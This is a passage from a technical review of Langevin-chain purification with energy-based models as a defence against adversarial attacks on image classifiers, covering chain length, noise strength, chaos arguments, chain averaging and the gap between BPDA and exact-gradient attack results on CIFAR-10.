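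### Confining the chain to a ball

Du and Mordatch avoided saturation more simply, by keeping every pixel value within 0.03 of its value in the starting image. This confines the chain to a small region around the input, usually called a ball, though a separate limit on each value makes it a cube. The image cannot become garish inside this region, whatever the energy looks like further away.

The ball is centred on the attacked image. Hill and colleagues argue that its edges will preserve part of the perturbation however many steps the chain runs. In an example with a single well, the clean value lies at the bottom of a well of width 0.1, and the attacker raises it by 8/255, or 0.0314. Without a ball, about 0.05% of that shift remains on average after 1,500 steps. With a ball of radius 0.03 (assuming this is on the 0-to-1 scale), the chain can only visit values between 0.0014 and 0.0614 above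 the clean one. It settles into the part of the well's bell curve inside this interval, which has an average of 0.0304. So 97% of the attacker's shift remains on average, whether the chain runs for 1,500 steps or a million.

The well is much wider than the ball, so its pull hardly varies from one side of the ball to the other, and the value wanders almost evenly around its starting point. A steeper well removes more of the shift, though about 72% remains at width 0.03.

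A ball ten times as large would keep only about 3% of the shift in the well of width 0.1. It would also let the chain change every pixel value by up to 0.3, nearly a third of the range, which is enough for a bad model to ruin the picture. The ball therefore preserves the attack along with the class unless it is much larger than the perturbation, and at that size it gives little protection against a slope. Du and Mordatch's model fits this account. In the table, its natural and robust accuracy both stayed almost exactly the same between 10 and 1,500 steps, as expected if the ball confined the chain. This evidence is only suggestive, because Hill and colleagues did not run the model with and without its ball.

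### Longer chains during training

Convergence is a matter of degree, and Crum and colleagues measured part of the range. They wanted to know whether better sampling in training would be worthwhile, because quantum computers might one day sample from an energy model more accurately than Langevin steps do. They used more Langevin steps as a stand-in for better sampling.

The experiment compared five energy models trained on CIFAR-10 with 50, 75, 100, 150 and 200 Langevin steps per update, respectively. Each model trained for 250,000 batches, with Adam for the first half and SGD for the second. At test time, all five purified images with 1,500 steps, and the classifier's logits were averaged over 150 chains. The attack was PGD on the classifier without purification, on 1,000 images, at strengths up to 11/255.

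The models trained with longer chains restored more of the attacked images to their correct labels, and kept more accuracy both on clean images and under a BPDA+EOT attack at 8/255. The gain on clean images is the most informative of the three, and is what one would expect if longer training chains make the steady state more realistic. Crum and colleagues also found that the classifier's confidence matched its accuracy more closely after purification by these models.

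The experiment can't separate the effect of longer chains from the effect of more sampling overall. All five models had the same number of batches, so the 200-step model used four times as many Langevin steps in total as the 50-step one. The fixed 1,500 steps at test time may also have suited some models better than others.

Crum and colleagues then estimated how many training steps a model would need for full recovery, meaning that the classifier does as well on purified attacked images as it originally did on clean ones. For each attack strength, they fitted a straight line to the error of the five models and extended it until it reached the original error. The estimates range from 247 to 655 steps. They deserve little weight because each line is fitted to only five points and extended to between 1.2 and 3.3 times the longest chain in the data, which had 200 steps.

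The shape of the curve is a further problem, because Crum and colleagues themselves describe the error as decaying exponentially. An exponential decay flattens out, so it reaches any given level later than a straight line through the same early points would. If it levels off above the classifier's original error, it never falls to that error.

The estimates are also inconsistent. They put full recovery at 338 steps with no attack, 247 at a strength of 5/255, 655 at 7/255 and 419 at 11/255, though the number should not fall as the attack gets stronger. The scatter shows how much the fitted lines depend on noise from single training runs and a test set of 1,000 images. Even the figure for no attack assumes that 1,500 steps under a good enough model would not reduce accuracy on clean photographs. The 2021 model lost eleven points there, and nothing in the five results shows that the loss can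 reach zero.

The range includes the 500 steps per update that Nijkamp and colleagues used to train their convergent models, but this is a coincidence. They needed 500 steps to get realistic long-run samples, and Hill and colleagues later reduced this to 100 by switching optimisers. Neither group was measuring recovery from an attack.

A direct test would not have needed much computing time, since Crum and colleagues put the training time for a 450-step model at about 3.25 days on one graphics processor. A few such runs from different random starts would show whether the error continues to fall beyond 200 steps. They would not show that the defence is secure, because "full recovery" here refers to an attack that ignores the purifier.

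## Choosing 1,500 steps on CIFAR-10

Long chains from a convergent model still end in realistic images, so the number of steps has to be chosen by measurement. Hill and colleagues varied K from 0 to 5,000 on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images. At each length they measured natural accuracy and robust accuracy under BPDA+EOT at 8/255, with the attacker averaging over seven chains.

### The sweep

Robust accuracy was almost zero for chains of up to 100 steps. It rose gradually with longer chains and levelled off at around 2,000 steps, while natural accuracy fell. The slow start fits the one-well example, in which clean and attacked chains were still easy to tell apart at 100 steps.

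Robust accuracy levelled off while natural accuracy, its upper limit, was falling. Longer chains probably still undid the attack on some images but lost the class of others, so the two effects roughly cancelled.

In *EBM Life Cycle*, Hill and colleagues note that the 2021 models stay stable for 100,000 steps or more, although the defence needs fewer than 2,000. Images from a 5,000-step chain should therefore still look like photographs, so image quality did not set the 1,500-step limit. After 5,000 steps, though, the classifier gives more images a label that doesn't match the original than it does after 1,500.

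Hill and colleagues settled on 1,500 steps as a good compromise between robust accuracy, natural accuracy and computing cost. They did not say how they weighed the three. One way to weigh the two accuracies is to suppose that a share q of incoming pictures carries an attack. Overall accuracy is then

(1 - q) × natural accuracy + q × robust accuracy

If one picture in ten carries an attack, a longer chain has to gain nine points of robust accuracy for each point of natural accuracy it loses to break even. A defender who expects few attacks should therefore choose a shorter chain than one who expects many. Stopping early also saves computation, since 2,000 steps take a third more computation per picture than 1,500.

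The sweep was too coarse to show that 1,500 steps was the best chain length. With 1,000 images, an accuracy near 50% has a sampling error of about ±3 points, and accuracy changes slowly with chain length, so a chain a few hundred steps shorter or longer might have done as well. Hill and colleagues also chose K on test images, which usually inflates the reported accuracy, though picking one number from a smooth curve should inflate it only slightly.

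The attack in the sweep was weaker than the one in the final evaluation because it averaged over seven chains instead of 15. This makes the random error in the attacker's gradient about 1.5 times as large, so some attacks fail that would otherwise succeed. Hill and colleagues say the robust accuracies in the sweep are slightly too high for this reason.

### From 95.3% to 54.9%

Hill and colleagues ran the final evaluation on all 10,000 test images. They classified each image by averaging over 150 chains and restarted the adaptive attack five times from random starting points.

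| Test | Images classified correctly | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Bare classifier, clean images | 9,530 | |
| 1,500 steps, clean images | 8,412 | -1,118 |
| 1,500 steps, PGD on the bare classifier at 8/255 | 7,891 | -521 |
| 1,500 steps, BPDA+EOT at 8/255 | 5,490 | -2,401 |

The 1,118 images were lost without any attack. Ten steps slightly raised accuracy on clean images, so the loss comes from the length of the chain. Some chains may have moved an image into a region that belongs to another class, which no later processing can undo. Other images may have kept their class information in a form that this classifier misread because it was trained only on ordinary images. Accuracy figures can't separate these two causes. Retraining the classifier on purified images would give some idea of how much each contributed, because it could recover only the misread images.

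An attacker who ignored the purifier caused the next 521 misclassifications. In the one-well example with width 0.1, almost nothing of a perturbation is left after 1,500 steps, so the attack could change the label only of images that were nearly tied between two classes. The five-point loss in accuracy suggests that the trained model has wider wells in some directions, or that quite a few clean images were so close to a class boundary after purification that a small remaining shift could change their label.

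The largest loss, 2,401 images, came when the attacker ran the purifier while searching for a perturbation. Such a perturbation may survive the chain in a direction where the energy is nearly flat, or it may push the image over an energy ridge so that the chain settles in the wrong class. A researcher could tell these apart by purifying the same attacked images with longer chains. A perturbation in a flat direction would continue to fade, but an image on the wrong side of a ridge would stay there. The sweep doesn't test this because the attacker computed new perturbations for each chain length.

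A few of the 2,401 may have failed by chance. The defended classifier's output still varies after averaging, and the attack tests it repeatedly, so an image near a decision boundary can be misclassified once even if it is usually classified correctly. Hill and colleagues suspect that this caused some of the late failures in attacks that ran for hundreds of steps.

The bare classifier gets every attacked image wrong, so on these numbers purification gives higher overall accuracy once about 17% of incoming images are attacked, assuming every attacker uses BPDA+EOT.

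### Stronger attacks on the same defence

Hill and colleagues checked whether their attack was strong enough. On 1,000 images, they ran it for many more steps and found that most of the successes came within the first 50, the number used in the main evaluation. They also increased the number of chains the attacker averaged over, and the attack stopped improving at 20 to 30 chains. They concluded that 54.9% was an accurate estimate of robust accuracy against BPDA+EOT. However, all these checks used BPDA's approximate gradient, and extra steps or chains can't correct errors from that approximation.

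Tests of related defences soon gave reasons for doubt. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) re-examined a range of defences that do extra computation on each test image. None significantly improved on a fixed classifier, and some weakened the classifier they were meant to protect. Lee and Kim (2023) examined BPDA in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*. The purifier of Yoon and colleagues, which uses far fewer Langevin steps, had a robust accuracy of 66.9% under BPDA at 8/255, but 33.5% when the attacker computed gradients through the purifier. Another defence's accuracy fell from 47.2% to zero. Lee and Kim did not test the 1,500-step chain.

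The reason for BPDA's weakness can be seen in the formula for one Langevin step. A small change in the current picture becomes a small change in the next one, multiplied by

Identity - (τ²/2)∇²U(X_k)

where ∇²U is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the energy curves. Over the whole chain, the change is multiplied by all 1,500 of these factors. BPDA replaces the product with the identity, as if every change reached the end of the chain intact. In a well of width 0.1, only 0.05% of a change is left after 1,500 steps, and in a well of width 0.3, 43% is left. The exact gradient therefore gives the wide direction about 800 times as much weight, while BPDA weights the two equally and spends much of the limited perturbation on changes that the chain will erase. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient at each pixel value, but that value usually contributes to many directions at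 once, so the wrong weights also produce wrong signs.

But after ten steps, 95% of a change remains in the narrow well and 99% in the wide one, so BPDA's equal weights are nearly right.

To get the exact product, standard software keeps the intermediate results of every step in the graphics card's memory. In tests by Du and colleagues, that memory ran out for chains longer than 150 steps. Their method runs the chain forward and saves only the picture and the noise at each step. It then goes backwards through the chain, reloading one picture at a time, recomputing that step and multiplying the gradient by that step's factor. This keeps memory use fixed but roughly doubles the running time.

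The original energy model uses leaky ReLU units, which multiply positive inputs by 1 and negative inputs by 0.05. The network is therefore made of flat pieces joined at kinks, and its second derivatives are zero almost everywhere. This makes the exact factor for each step the identity, so the exact gradient is the same as BPDA's. The chain still pulls nearby pictures together, because the slope changes whenever a picture crosses a kink, but a derivative taken at a single point misses those changes. Du and colleagues therefore retrained the model with smooth units, and only that version could be attacked with a more informative gradient.

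| Energy model | Attack at 8/255 | Test images | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 2021 test | BPDA+EOT, fixed step | 10,000 | 84.1% | 54.9% |
| Original, 2026 test | BPDA+EOT, adaptive step | 510 | 81.1% | 53.5% |
| Smooth, 2026 test | BPDA+EOT, adaptive step | 510 | 84.5% | 55.1% |
| Smooth, 2026 test | BPDA+EOT, fixed step | 510 | 84.5% | 49.8% |
| Smooth, 2026 test | Exact gradient, fixed step | 510 | 84.5% | 6.1% |

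"Step" here means the size of the attacker's moves, not the Langevin steps. The sampling error on 510 images is about ±4 points near 50% and ±2 points near 6%.

The 2026 test of the original model reproduces the 2021 result. Du and colleagues got the 2026 figure of 53.5% by saving the images at the end of the attack and classifying them again with 50 chains, so accidental failures during the attack can't have lowered the 2021 figure by much. With the smooth model, 431 of the 510 clean images were classified correctly after purification, and 31 were still classified correctly after the exact-gradient attack.

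The 6.1% was measured on the smooth model, and 54.9% is still an upper estimate for the original, since no published attack on it has used a better gradient. But the two models are close in natural accuracy, and they differ by less than two points under the same adaptive-step attack. The kinks in the original make a weakness hard to find but do not remove it, the same pattern Athalye and colleagues found in earlier defences. A quick check would be to run the original model on the pictures that fooled the smooth one. Du and colleagues do not report this test, and they leave models without smooth units to future work.

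If the original model is as weak as the smooth one, the defence is rarely worth using. With the smooth model's figures, purification beats the bare classifier only when about 63% or more of incoming images are adversarial, compared with 17% with the 2021 figures.

The exact-gradient result is also a reason to reconsider the choice of K. BPDA's growing error may account for much of the rise in robust accuracy between 100 and 2,000 steps. A sweep over K under the stronger attack would show how much, but Du and colleagues ran the energy model only at 1,500 steps.

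### Adversarial training as the comparison

The 2021 result attracted attention because it appeared to match adversarial training. The table gives the natural accuracy and then the robust accuracy that Hill and colleagues reported on three datasets. SVHN contains small photographs of house numbers in ten classes, one per digit. CIFAR-100 has pictures like those in CIFAR-10, but in 100 classes.

| Dataset | 1,500-step purification, BPDA+EOT at 8/255 | Standard adversarial training, white-box attacks at 8/255 |
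|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 84.1% / 54.9% | 87.3% / 45.8% |
| SVHN | 92.2% / 67.6% | 89.6% / 50.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 51.7% / 26.1% | 59.6% / 25.5% |

On CIFAR-10, Hill and colleagues also listed two improved forms of adversarial training, tested with PGD, a white-box attack (one that uses full knowledge of the network). One had a robust accuracy of 56.4%, about the same as purification, and the other, which used extra unlabelled images, reached 62.5%. Earlier defences that processed the image before classification had done far worse under adaptive attacks. One that also used Langevin steps had a robust accuracy of 0.5%, and two others had 9% and 15%. Hill and colleagues therefore described theirs as the first method to effectively secure an ordinarily trained classifier.

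The comparison was uneven, though this was hard to see at the time. PGD can use the exact gradient of an adversarially trained classifier because there is no purifier in front of it, so the measured accuracy is probably fairly close to the true one. The accuracy for purification was measured using an approximate gradient through 1,500 steps. If the smooth model's 6.1% is a fair guide, standard adversarial training was several times as robust as purification on CIFAR-10.

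Hill and colleagues also claimed an advantage against attacks limited by ℓ2 distance, which is the square root of the sum of squared changes over all 3,072 values in a picture. This limit lets an attacker change a few values a lot or many values a little. Under medium and large ℓ2 attacks, purification was much more robust than standard adversarial training, and it also beat the version that used unlabelled images. Hill and colleagues suggested that adversarial training prepares a classifier for one kind of attack, whereas the energy model is trained without any attacks.

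That reasoning may be sound, but the size of the advantage is doubtful. At an ℓ2 limit of 0.5, Du and colleagues measured the smooth model's robust accuracy at 73.1% under BPDA+EOT and 41.8% under the exact-gradient attack. Changing every value by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 distance of 1.74, so the exact-gradient attack cut accuracy to half its natural level with less than a third of that distance.

### House numbers and finer classes

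Hill and colleagues reused all their CIFAR-10 settings on SVHN and CIFAR-100, including the 1,500 steps, so nobody tuned K for either dataset. Neither dataset has been tested with exact gradients, so the two robust accuracies from 2021 are upper estimates. The natural accuracies are more reliable, but we can't calculate how much accuracy the chain loses because the results leave out the bare classifier's accuracy on those datasets.

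The perturbation limit is 8/255 in all three cases, so the time needed to erase a perturbation depends on the shape of the energy and not on the number of classes. However, the time before a chain loses the class depends on how the classes are defined. CIFAR-100, for example, has separate classes for maple, oak and willow trees. Any ridge the energy model puts between maples and oaks is probably lower than the one between frogs and trucks, and a chain started from a maple image has more neighbouring classes to drift into.

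As a rough guide, in the two-well example with a ridge of height 3, about 3% of chains have left their first well after 1,500 steps. If each well had five neighbours behind ridges of that height, about 16% would have left, so having more neighbours lowers the maximum usable chain length. Stopping at 1,000 steps would reduce the 16% to about 11%, and stopping at 500 would reduce it to about 6%. However, in wells of width 0.1, the attack could still shift label shares by up to 52 points at 500 steps.

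For some pairs of classes, there may be no chain length K that removes the adversarial perturbation and keeps the label. If the energy model, which is trained without labels, puts maples and oaks in one region, the chain moves from one to the other within a few hundred steps, about as fast as it removes the perturbation.

The CIFAR-100 results are consistent with this. Natural accuracy after purification was eight points lower than with standard adversarial training on CIFAR-100 and three points lower on CIFAR-10, but higher on SVHN. However, CIFAR-100 is harder for any classifier, so a better test would be to sweep K on clean images, which requires no attack. If lost distinctions between classes are the problem, natural accuracy should begin to fall at a smaller K on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10. Hill and colleagues suggested that keeping an image's appearance more stable during sampling could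 help considerably where classification depends on precise details.

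## Setting the strength of the noise

Hill and colleagues varied the chain length while keeping the noise at the strength they had used in training. In a separate experiment, they multiplied the noise in every Langevin step by a number η:

X_{k+1} = X_k - (τ²/2)∇U(X_k) + ητZ_k

Setting η = 1 gives the ordinary step. At η = 0 the chain becomes gradient descent, which only moves an image downhill in energy. At large η the random pushes outweigh the gradient and the picture dissolves into static. (Some newer defences instead add one large dose of noise before purification.)

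In the one-well example with width 0.1, η doesn't affect how fast the gradient shrinks the attacker's shift. But the noise spreads each pixel value in proportion to η, so the KL divergence between the clean and attacked chains is proportional to 1/η². After 1,000 steps, the attack can change the label shares by up to 9 percentage points at η = 0.5, 5 at η = 1 and 2 at η = 2. Doubling η lowers the divergence by only as much as 139 extra steps would.

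Stronger noise also makes a chain more likely to lose the class. In the two-well example, Kramers' formula for the mean crossing time contains the factor e^{h/η²}, where h is the height of the ridge. With h = 5, the mean crossing time is 453,000 steps at η = 0.95, 264,000 at η = 1 and 166,000 at η = 1.05. At η = 2, the exact integral gives about 7,600 steps, and 16% of chains are in the wrong well after 1,500 steps.

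### A narrow window

In that example, a 5% change in the noise has little effect on a 1,500-step chain. Trained image models are more sensitive. Hill and colleagues show steady-state images at η = 0.5, 0.95, 1, 1.05 and 2, and report that they are realistic only in a small window around 1. Below this window the gradient dominates and the images are oversaturated, while above it they are noisy.

The window lies at 1 because training adjusts the energy until chains run at η = 1 produce images that resemble photographs. It is narrow partly because an image has many values. With 3,072 independent values in wells, the average energy of the chain's images is 1,536η², and at η = 1 the energy of individual images typically varies by about 39 around that average. Raising η to 1.05 widens the spread of each value by only 5%, too little to notice, but raises the average energy by 157, four times the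 typical variation.

A small change in η can also change which kind of image is most probable. Suppose that a region of saturated images is 10% narrower than the region of realistic ones along each of the 3,072 directions, and that its energy is 324 units lower. The two regions are equally probable at η = 1, but at η = 0.95 the saturated region is about e³⁵ times as probable. Stronger noise instead favours broad regions of higher energy, which contain noisy images.

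These probabilities describe the steady state, which a chain of 1,500 steps may be far from reaching. The range of noise strengths that works for purification could therefore be wider than the range that works for steady-state images. Hill and colleagues measured accuracy only at η = 1, so their experiment doesn't show how quickly the defence gets worse above or below that value.

### The Lyapunov exponent

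Hill and colleagues also measured how η affects the maximal Lyapunov exponent, which describes whether a tiny difference between two starting points grows or shrinks. Imagine two chains that start from almost identical images and receive exactly the same random numbers Z_k at every step. If δ(t) is the difference between them after time t, the exponent is

λ = lim (1/t) log(|δ(t)| / |δ(0)|) as t → ∞

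If λ is positive, the gap grows exponentially on average and the system is called chaotic. If λ is negative, the gap shrinks exponentially.

One long run of a pair of chains can't measure the exponent, because a growing gap soon stops being tiny and a shrinking one disappears in rounding error. Hill and colleagues used a method that Giancarlo Benettin and colleagues published in 1976. It runs the pair for a short time, records the logarithm of the factor by which the gap changed, and moves the second chain along the line between the two chains until the gap is back to its original size. Averaging the logarithms over many repeats gives the exponent.

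The reported exponent was 0 at low η and became positive at higher η, with η = 1 just above the transition. Hill and colleagues conclude that their defence operates in a critical interval, where the gradient forces that form patterns balance the noise that disrupts them. They present chaos as a second reason why long chains erase perturbations.

### Whether chaos erases the perturbation

The exponent describes two chains that share their noise, but a purifier draws new noise for every chain. The averaged prediction depends only on the distribution of final images, so an attack has no effect on it if the clean and attacked images lead to the same distribution. This holds even if the two chains would end far apart whenever they shared the same noise. Chaos is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for erasure.

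A single well can erase a perturbation without chaos. Two chains that share their noise in a well of width 0.1 get 0.5% closer at every step, so the Lyapunov exponent is about -0.005 per step, and 1,500 steps erase the perturbation almost completely. *Synchronization by noise* (Flandoli, Gess and Scheutzow, 2014) gives the same example in continuous time, where a gap of x - y shrinks to (x - y)e^{-t} after time t.

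This contradicts Hill and colleagues' claim that the exponent of such a system is at least 0. They argue that a displacement along the gradient flow neither grows nor shrinks. That is true of a noiseless system that keeps moving, where a point that starts slightly ahead on a path stays slightly ahead in time. The argument fails for a system that settles at the bottom of a well, and for one with noise, where a chain that starts ahead receives different random pushes at each place along the path.

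In one dimension, the exponent is negative for any smooth energy that confines the chain. The exponent is the average of -U''/2, the relative rate at which a small gap changes. Under the density exp(-U), the average of U'' equals the average of (U')², which is positive. In many dimensions, the same argument shows that the sum of the exponents for all directions is negative, although the largest could still be positive.

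A negative exponent can even help the defender. If the clean and attacked chains reach the same image whenever they share the same noise, they must have the same distribution.

Chaos doesn't guarantee erasure. Suppose that half of an image's values evolve chaotically and the other half sit in independent wells of width 0.3. The maximal exponent is positive because it reflects only the fastest-growing direction, but 43% of any shift in the wells remains after 1,500 steps. An attacker who changes only the values in the wells by 8/255 can shift the label shares by up to 68 points.

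The exponent is also a poor guide to larger displacements, because it measures what happens to infinitesimal gaps between paths. An attack at 8/255 can move an image by 1.74 in ℓ2 distance. Scheutzow and Vorkastner (2017), in *Synchronization, Lyapunov exponents and stable manifolds for random dynamical systems*, construct a one-dimensional system with a negative exponent in which every path that starts away from a fixed point runs off to infinity. Running the system backwards in time gives a positive exponent, even though the paths then converge.

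### Doubts about the measurement

Flandoli and colleagues give a reason to check the positive exponent itself. They prove that, in the two-well energy and its higher-dimensional versions, chains that share their noise eventually converge to one another, even from different wells. Under technical conditions, they prove a weaker form of convergence for systems driven by an energy gradient and equal noise in all directions. A positive exponent is hard to reconcile with such convergence. *Noise dependent synchronization of a degenerate SDE* (2016) covers a related two-well system with noise in only some directions, where a positive exponent rules it out.

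The theorems assume a smooth energy and continuous time, so they don't refute the 2021 measurement. The 2021 energy is piecewise linear, with kinks where the pieces meet, so two images that are infinitesimally close almost always have the same gradient. Taken literally, the definition gives an exponent of 0 at every η. The positive values presumably arise because the numerical method keeps the two chains a small but finite distance apart, so they sometimes fall on opposite sides of a kink. If so, the result may depend on the distance chosen. Repeating the measurement on a smooth network, with several distances and step sizes, would show whether the chaos is real.

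### Chaos and the attacker's gradient

Hill and colleagues also use chaos to explain why BPDA attacks struggle. A chaotic chain would magnify each small change the attacker makes to a perturbation, so it would be hard to tell which changes helped. This explanation is more plausible than the argument about erasure, since it concerns how hard the attacker's search is. But if an attack fails only for this reason, a damaging perturbation may still exist, and a better search could find it.

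The exact-gradient attack by Du and colleagues indirectly tests for chaos. Strong chaos would have made the product of the 1,500 derivatives grow exponentially and vary wildly from chain to chain, making the gradients useless. The attack still broke most images, so any chaos in their smooth version of the model was too weak to have that effect.

Crum and colleagues later cited the chaos argument as theoretical support for purification, but their experiments don't test it. A direct test would be to purify the same clean and attacked images at several values of η on both sides of the transition, average the logits over many chains, and compare the averages. If chaos causes the erasure, the difference between the clean and attacked averages should shrink noticeably once the exponent becomes positive.

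### Temperature

Many papers describe the strength of the noise as a temperature T. The energy is divided by T, which gives the density exp(-U/T)/Z and the step

X_{k+1} = X_k - (τ²/(2T))∇U(X_k) + τZ_k

According to Crum and colleagues, a sampler that multiplies the gradient by α and the noise by σ has a temperature T given by 1/T = 2α/σ². In the step with η, α is τ²/2 and σ is ητ, so T = η². An η of 0.95 or 1.05 therefore gives a temperature of about 0.90 or 1.10.

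The conversion is useful only if a paper states its settings unambiguously. Crum and colleagues list a step size α of 0.01 and a noise σ of 0.01 for their own models. By their formula, 1/T is 200, but if the 0.01 is instead the τ of Hill and colleagues, whose method they follow, 1/T is 1.

In *EBM Life Cycle*, Hill and colleagues used τ = 0.01 and a temperature of 0.0001 on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, which has larger photographs in 1,000 categories, they used τ = 0.02 and a temperature of 0.00001. They say that the temperature controls the strength of the gradient early in training, but don't show where it enters the update. If it divides the energy in the usual way, the gradient multiplier is 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and 20 on ImageNet, compared with 0.00005 in 2021.

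Direct conversion of these temperatures gives η = 0.01 and η = 0.003, far outside the 2021 window. The values are consistent with that window because a network trained at a low temperature learns energies on a smaller scale. An energy difference of 0.001 at T = 0.0001 has the same effect as a difference of 10 at T = 1. So η = 1 means the noise strength that a particular model was trained with, and a temperature that suits one model is a poor guide to the right temperature for another. For a trained model, though, raising the temperature by 10% has the same effect on the steady state as raising η by about 5%.

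### Step size and step count

With the temperature fixed, the step size mainly sets how far the chain progresses per step. For an energy with curvature 1/s² at the bottom of its wells, the chain forgets a displacement in about 2Ts²/τ² steps, and the crossing time is proportional to (T/τ²)e^{h/T}. Doubling τ therefore divides both times by four and leaves their ratio unchanged. In the two-well example, a crossing takes about 1,320 times as long as forgetting at any small step size. Only a change in temperature alters this ratio, which is about 2,260 at T = 0.90 and 830 at T = 1.10.

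This makes Kτ² a better measure of chain length than K. The table converts the published settings into steps of size 0.01, assuming all models use the same scale for pixel values.

| Use | K | τ | Temperature | Equivalent steps at τ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 defence, 2021 | 1,500 | 0.01 | 1 | 1,500 |
| CIFAR-10 defence, 2022 | 1,500 or 2,000 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 1,500 or 2,000 |
| ImageNet defence, 2022 | 200 | 0.02 | 0.00001 | 800 |
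| CIFAR-10 image generation, 2022 | 350 | 0.005 | 0.0001 | 88 |

*EBM Life Cycle* gives 1,500 steps for the CIFAR-10 defence in its main text and 2,000 in its list of settings. The ImageNet chain has fewer steps than the chain for generating CIFAR-10 images, but is about nine times as long measured by Kτ². Even Kτ² doesn't fully determine how much information a chain loses, because the loss also depends on the shape of each model's energy at its own temperature.

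It would be tempting to save computation by taking a few large steps. The limit is set by the narrowest wells, since a chain becomes unstable when τ exceeds twice a well's width. Well before that, it spreads too far, with a variance that is too large by the factor

1 / (1 - τ²/(4s²))

In a well of width 0.03, the spread is too wide by 1.4% at τ = 0.01 and by 6.1% at τ = 0.02. In directions this narrow, doubling the step size has nearly the same effect as raising η to 1.05, which could push a model out of a narrow window. Training with the larger step can compensate, because the model then learns an energy that gives realistic images despite the error. In *EBM Life Cycle*, Hill and colleagues used the same step size and temperature for training and defence on each dataset.

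## Averaging over many chains, and what it costs

Hill and colleagues average the classifier's logits over many random chains. To define what that average estimates, write T(x) for the random image that K Langevin steps produce from an image x, and f for the classifier. The averaged prediction is the expected value of the logits:

F(x) = E[f(T(x))]

The defended classifier chooses the class with the largest entry in F(x). Although T(x) is random, F(x) is a fixed list of ten numbers for each image, just as it would be for an ordinary classifier. Nobody can compute it exactly, because that would take infinitely many chains. The defender instead runs H independent chains from the same input, which end in the images x̂_1 to x̂_H, and takes the mean of their logits:

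F̂_H(x) = (f(x̂_1) + ... + f(x̂_H)) / H

The random error in this estimate shrinks in proportion to 1/√H, so it is about 5.5 times smaller with 150 chains than with five.

### A vote between two classes

A vote is simpler to calculate than an average of logits. Suppose there are two classes and each chain independently ends in the correct class with a fixed probability. The table gives the chance that the majority vote is correct, with ties broken at random.

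| One chain | Majority of 15 | Majority of 150 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 79% | 99% |
| 55% | 65% | 89% |
| 51% | 53% | 60% |
| 45% | 35% | 11% |
| 40% | 21% | 1% |

Averaging logits also takes account of how strongly each chain favours a class, so it can give a different answer from the vote. If two chains favour "frog" by one unit each and a third favours "truck" by three, the vote gives "frog" and the average gives "truck". If the gap between the two logits is normally distributed and favours the right class 60% of the time, the average over 15 chains is right about 84% of the time, compared with 79% for the vote.

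Averaging recovers class information that single chains lose. In the two-well example with a ridge of height 5, after 100,000 steps only about 73% of chains are in the well where they started, but a majority vote of 15 such chains gives the right well more than 97% of the time. This is consistent with the data-processing inequality, which limits any number of chains to the information in the photograph they started from. Each chain loses a different random part of that information, so several chains together can keep more of it than one.

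The defender can therefore run longer chains, but the gain is limited. After K steps, the majority's share of the chains exceeds one half by e^{-2K/T}/2, where T is the mean crossing time, and the number of chains needed for a reliable vote grows as the inverse square of that excess. Ten times as many chains allow about 0.58T more steps, which is about 9,000 steps for the ridge of height 2.

Averaging also makes a leftover perturbation easier to detect. The KL divergence between the clean and attacked chains adds up over independent chains, so 150 chains have 150 times the divergence of one. In wells of width 0.1, after 1,000 steps, an attack on a 150-chain vote can change the chance of a given final label by up to 52 percentage points, the same as for a single chain after 500 steps. After 1,500 steps, the limit for 150 chains falls to 5 points. In these wells, averaging over H chains requires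 about 100 × ln(H) extra steps for the same protection, or about 500 for 150 chains. That is few compared with the thousands of steps that averaging makes possible, as long as the ridges between classes are high.

### A shifted average

The last two rows of the table show the limit of averaging. If an attack lowers the chance that one chain is right from 60% to 40%, a majority vote of 150 chains is right only 1% of the time. Averaging reduces variance, the random scatter of F̂_H(x) around F(x). It can't correct bias, which here means that the attacker has shifted F(x) itself towards the wrong class, so adding chains makes the wrong answer more likely.

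Du and colleagues measured both effects on their smooth version of the 2021 model. They saved the attacked images and classified them again with one chain and with 50.

| Test on 510 CIFAR-10 images | 1 chain | 50 chains |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 75.9% | 84.5% |
| BPDA+EOT at 8/255, fixed step | 44.1% | 49.8% |
| BPDA+EOT at 8/255, adaptive step | 56.7% | 55.1% |
| Exact gradient at 8/255 | 8.4% | 6.1% |
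| BPDA+EOT at ℓ2 distance 0.5 | 63.3% | 73.1% |
| Exact gradient at ℓ2 distance 0.5 | 42.0% | 41.8% |

On clean images, averaging raised the number of correct labels from 387 to 431, probably because most chains were right on the extra images and the single chain had been wrong by chance. Under the exact-gradient attack at 8/255, the number fell from 43 to 31. The attack had probably turned most chains to the wrong class on some of the 43 images, which the single chain had labelled correctly by chance. The two effects roughly cancelled in the last row.

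Averaging most clearly helps natural accuracy. Without it, the smooth model would lose about 19 points on clean images instead of 11.

### How many chains are enough

In 2021, Hill and colleagues found that many images got different labels in different runs when they averaged over about ten chains, but consistently got the correct label with about 150. Similarly, in the voting example, an image that a single chain classifies correctly 60% of the time would get the wrong label in about 27% of ten-chain votes and less than 1% of 150-chain votes.

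They illustrate the difference with two images that F classifies correctly. For one, the logits of the right class and the runner-up were well apart even with only five chains. For the other, the logits still overlapped at 150 chains, so a wrong label remained likely. No fixed H is enough for every image, because the gap between the top two classes can be arbitrarily small.

In the test where the attack stopped improving at 20 to 30 chains, they also varied the defender's number of chains. The defence was close to its maximum at 150 chains and would have gained slightly from more. The main evaluation gave the attacker 15 chains, so the attack was slightly weaker than it could have been. They expected five random restarts to reduce this gap.

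The attacker probably needs fewer chains than the defender, who needs the right final answer at every check. Each attack step needs only a rough direction, and random errors in one step can cancel out over the next 50.

Exact gradients don't seem to change this pattern. *ADBM* (2024) describes an attack with exact gradients on a diffusion-based purifier, and neither more chains nor more attack steps raised its success rate further. But this levelling-off shows the limit of only one kind of attack. In *DiffHammer*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) argue that averaging the gradient over all purified copies can itself weaken an attack, and they target the vulnerable copies instead. If a change in one direction would make the classifier mislabel some copies and a change in another direction would make it mislabel others, the average gradient may point in neither direction.

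### Chance errors counted as successful attacks

One chance error during the attack is enough for an image to count as broken if the evaluator accepts the first wrong label. Hill and colleagues objected that earlier evaluations judged random defences either on a single run or on the 10 to 30 runs the attacker used, and so could record a correctly classified image as adversarial.

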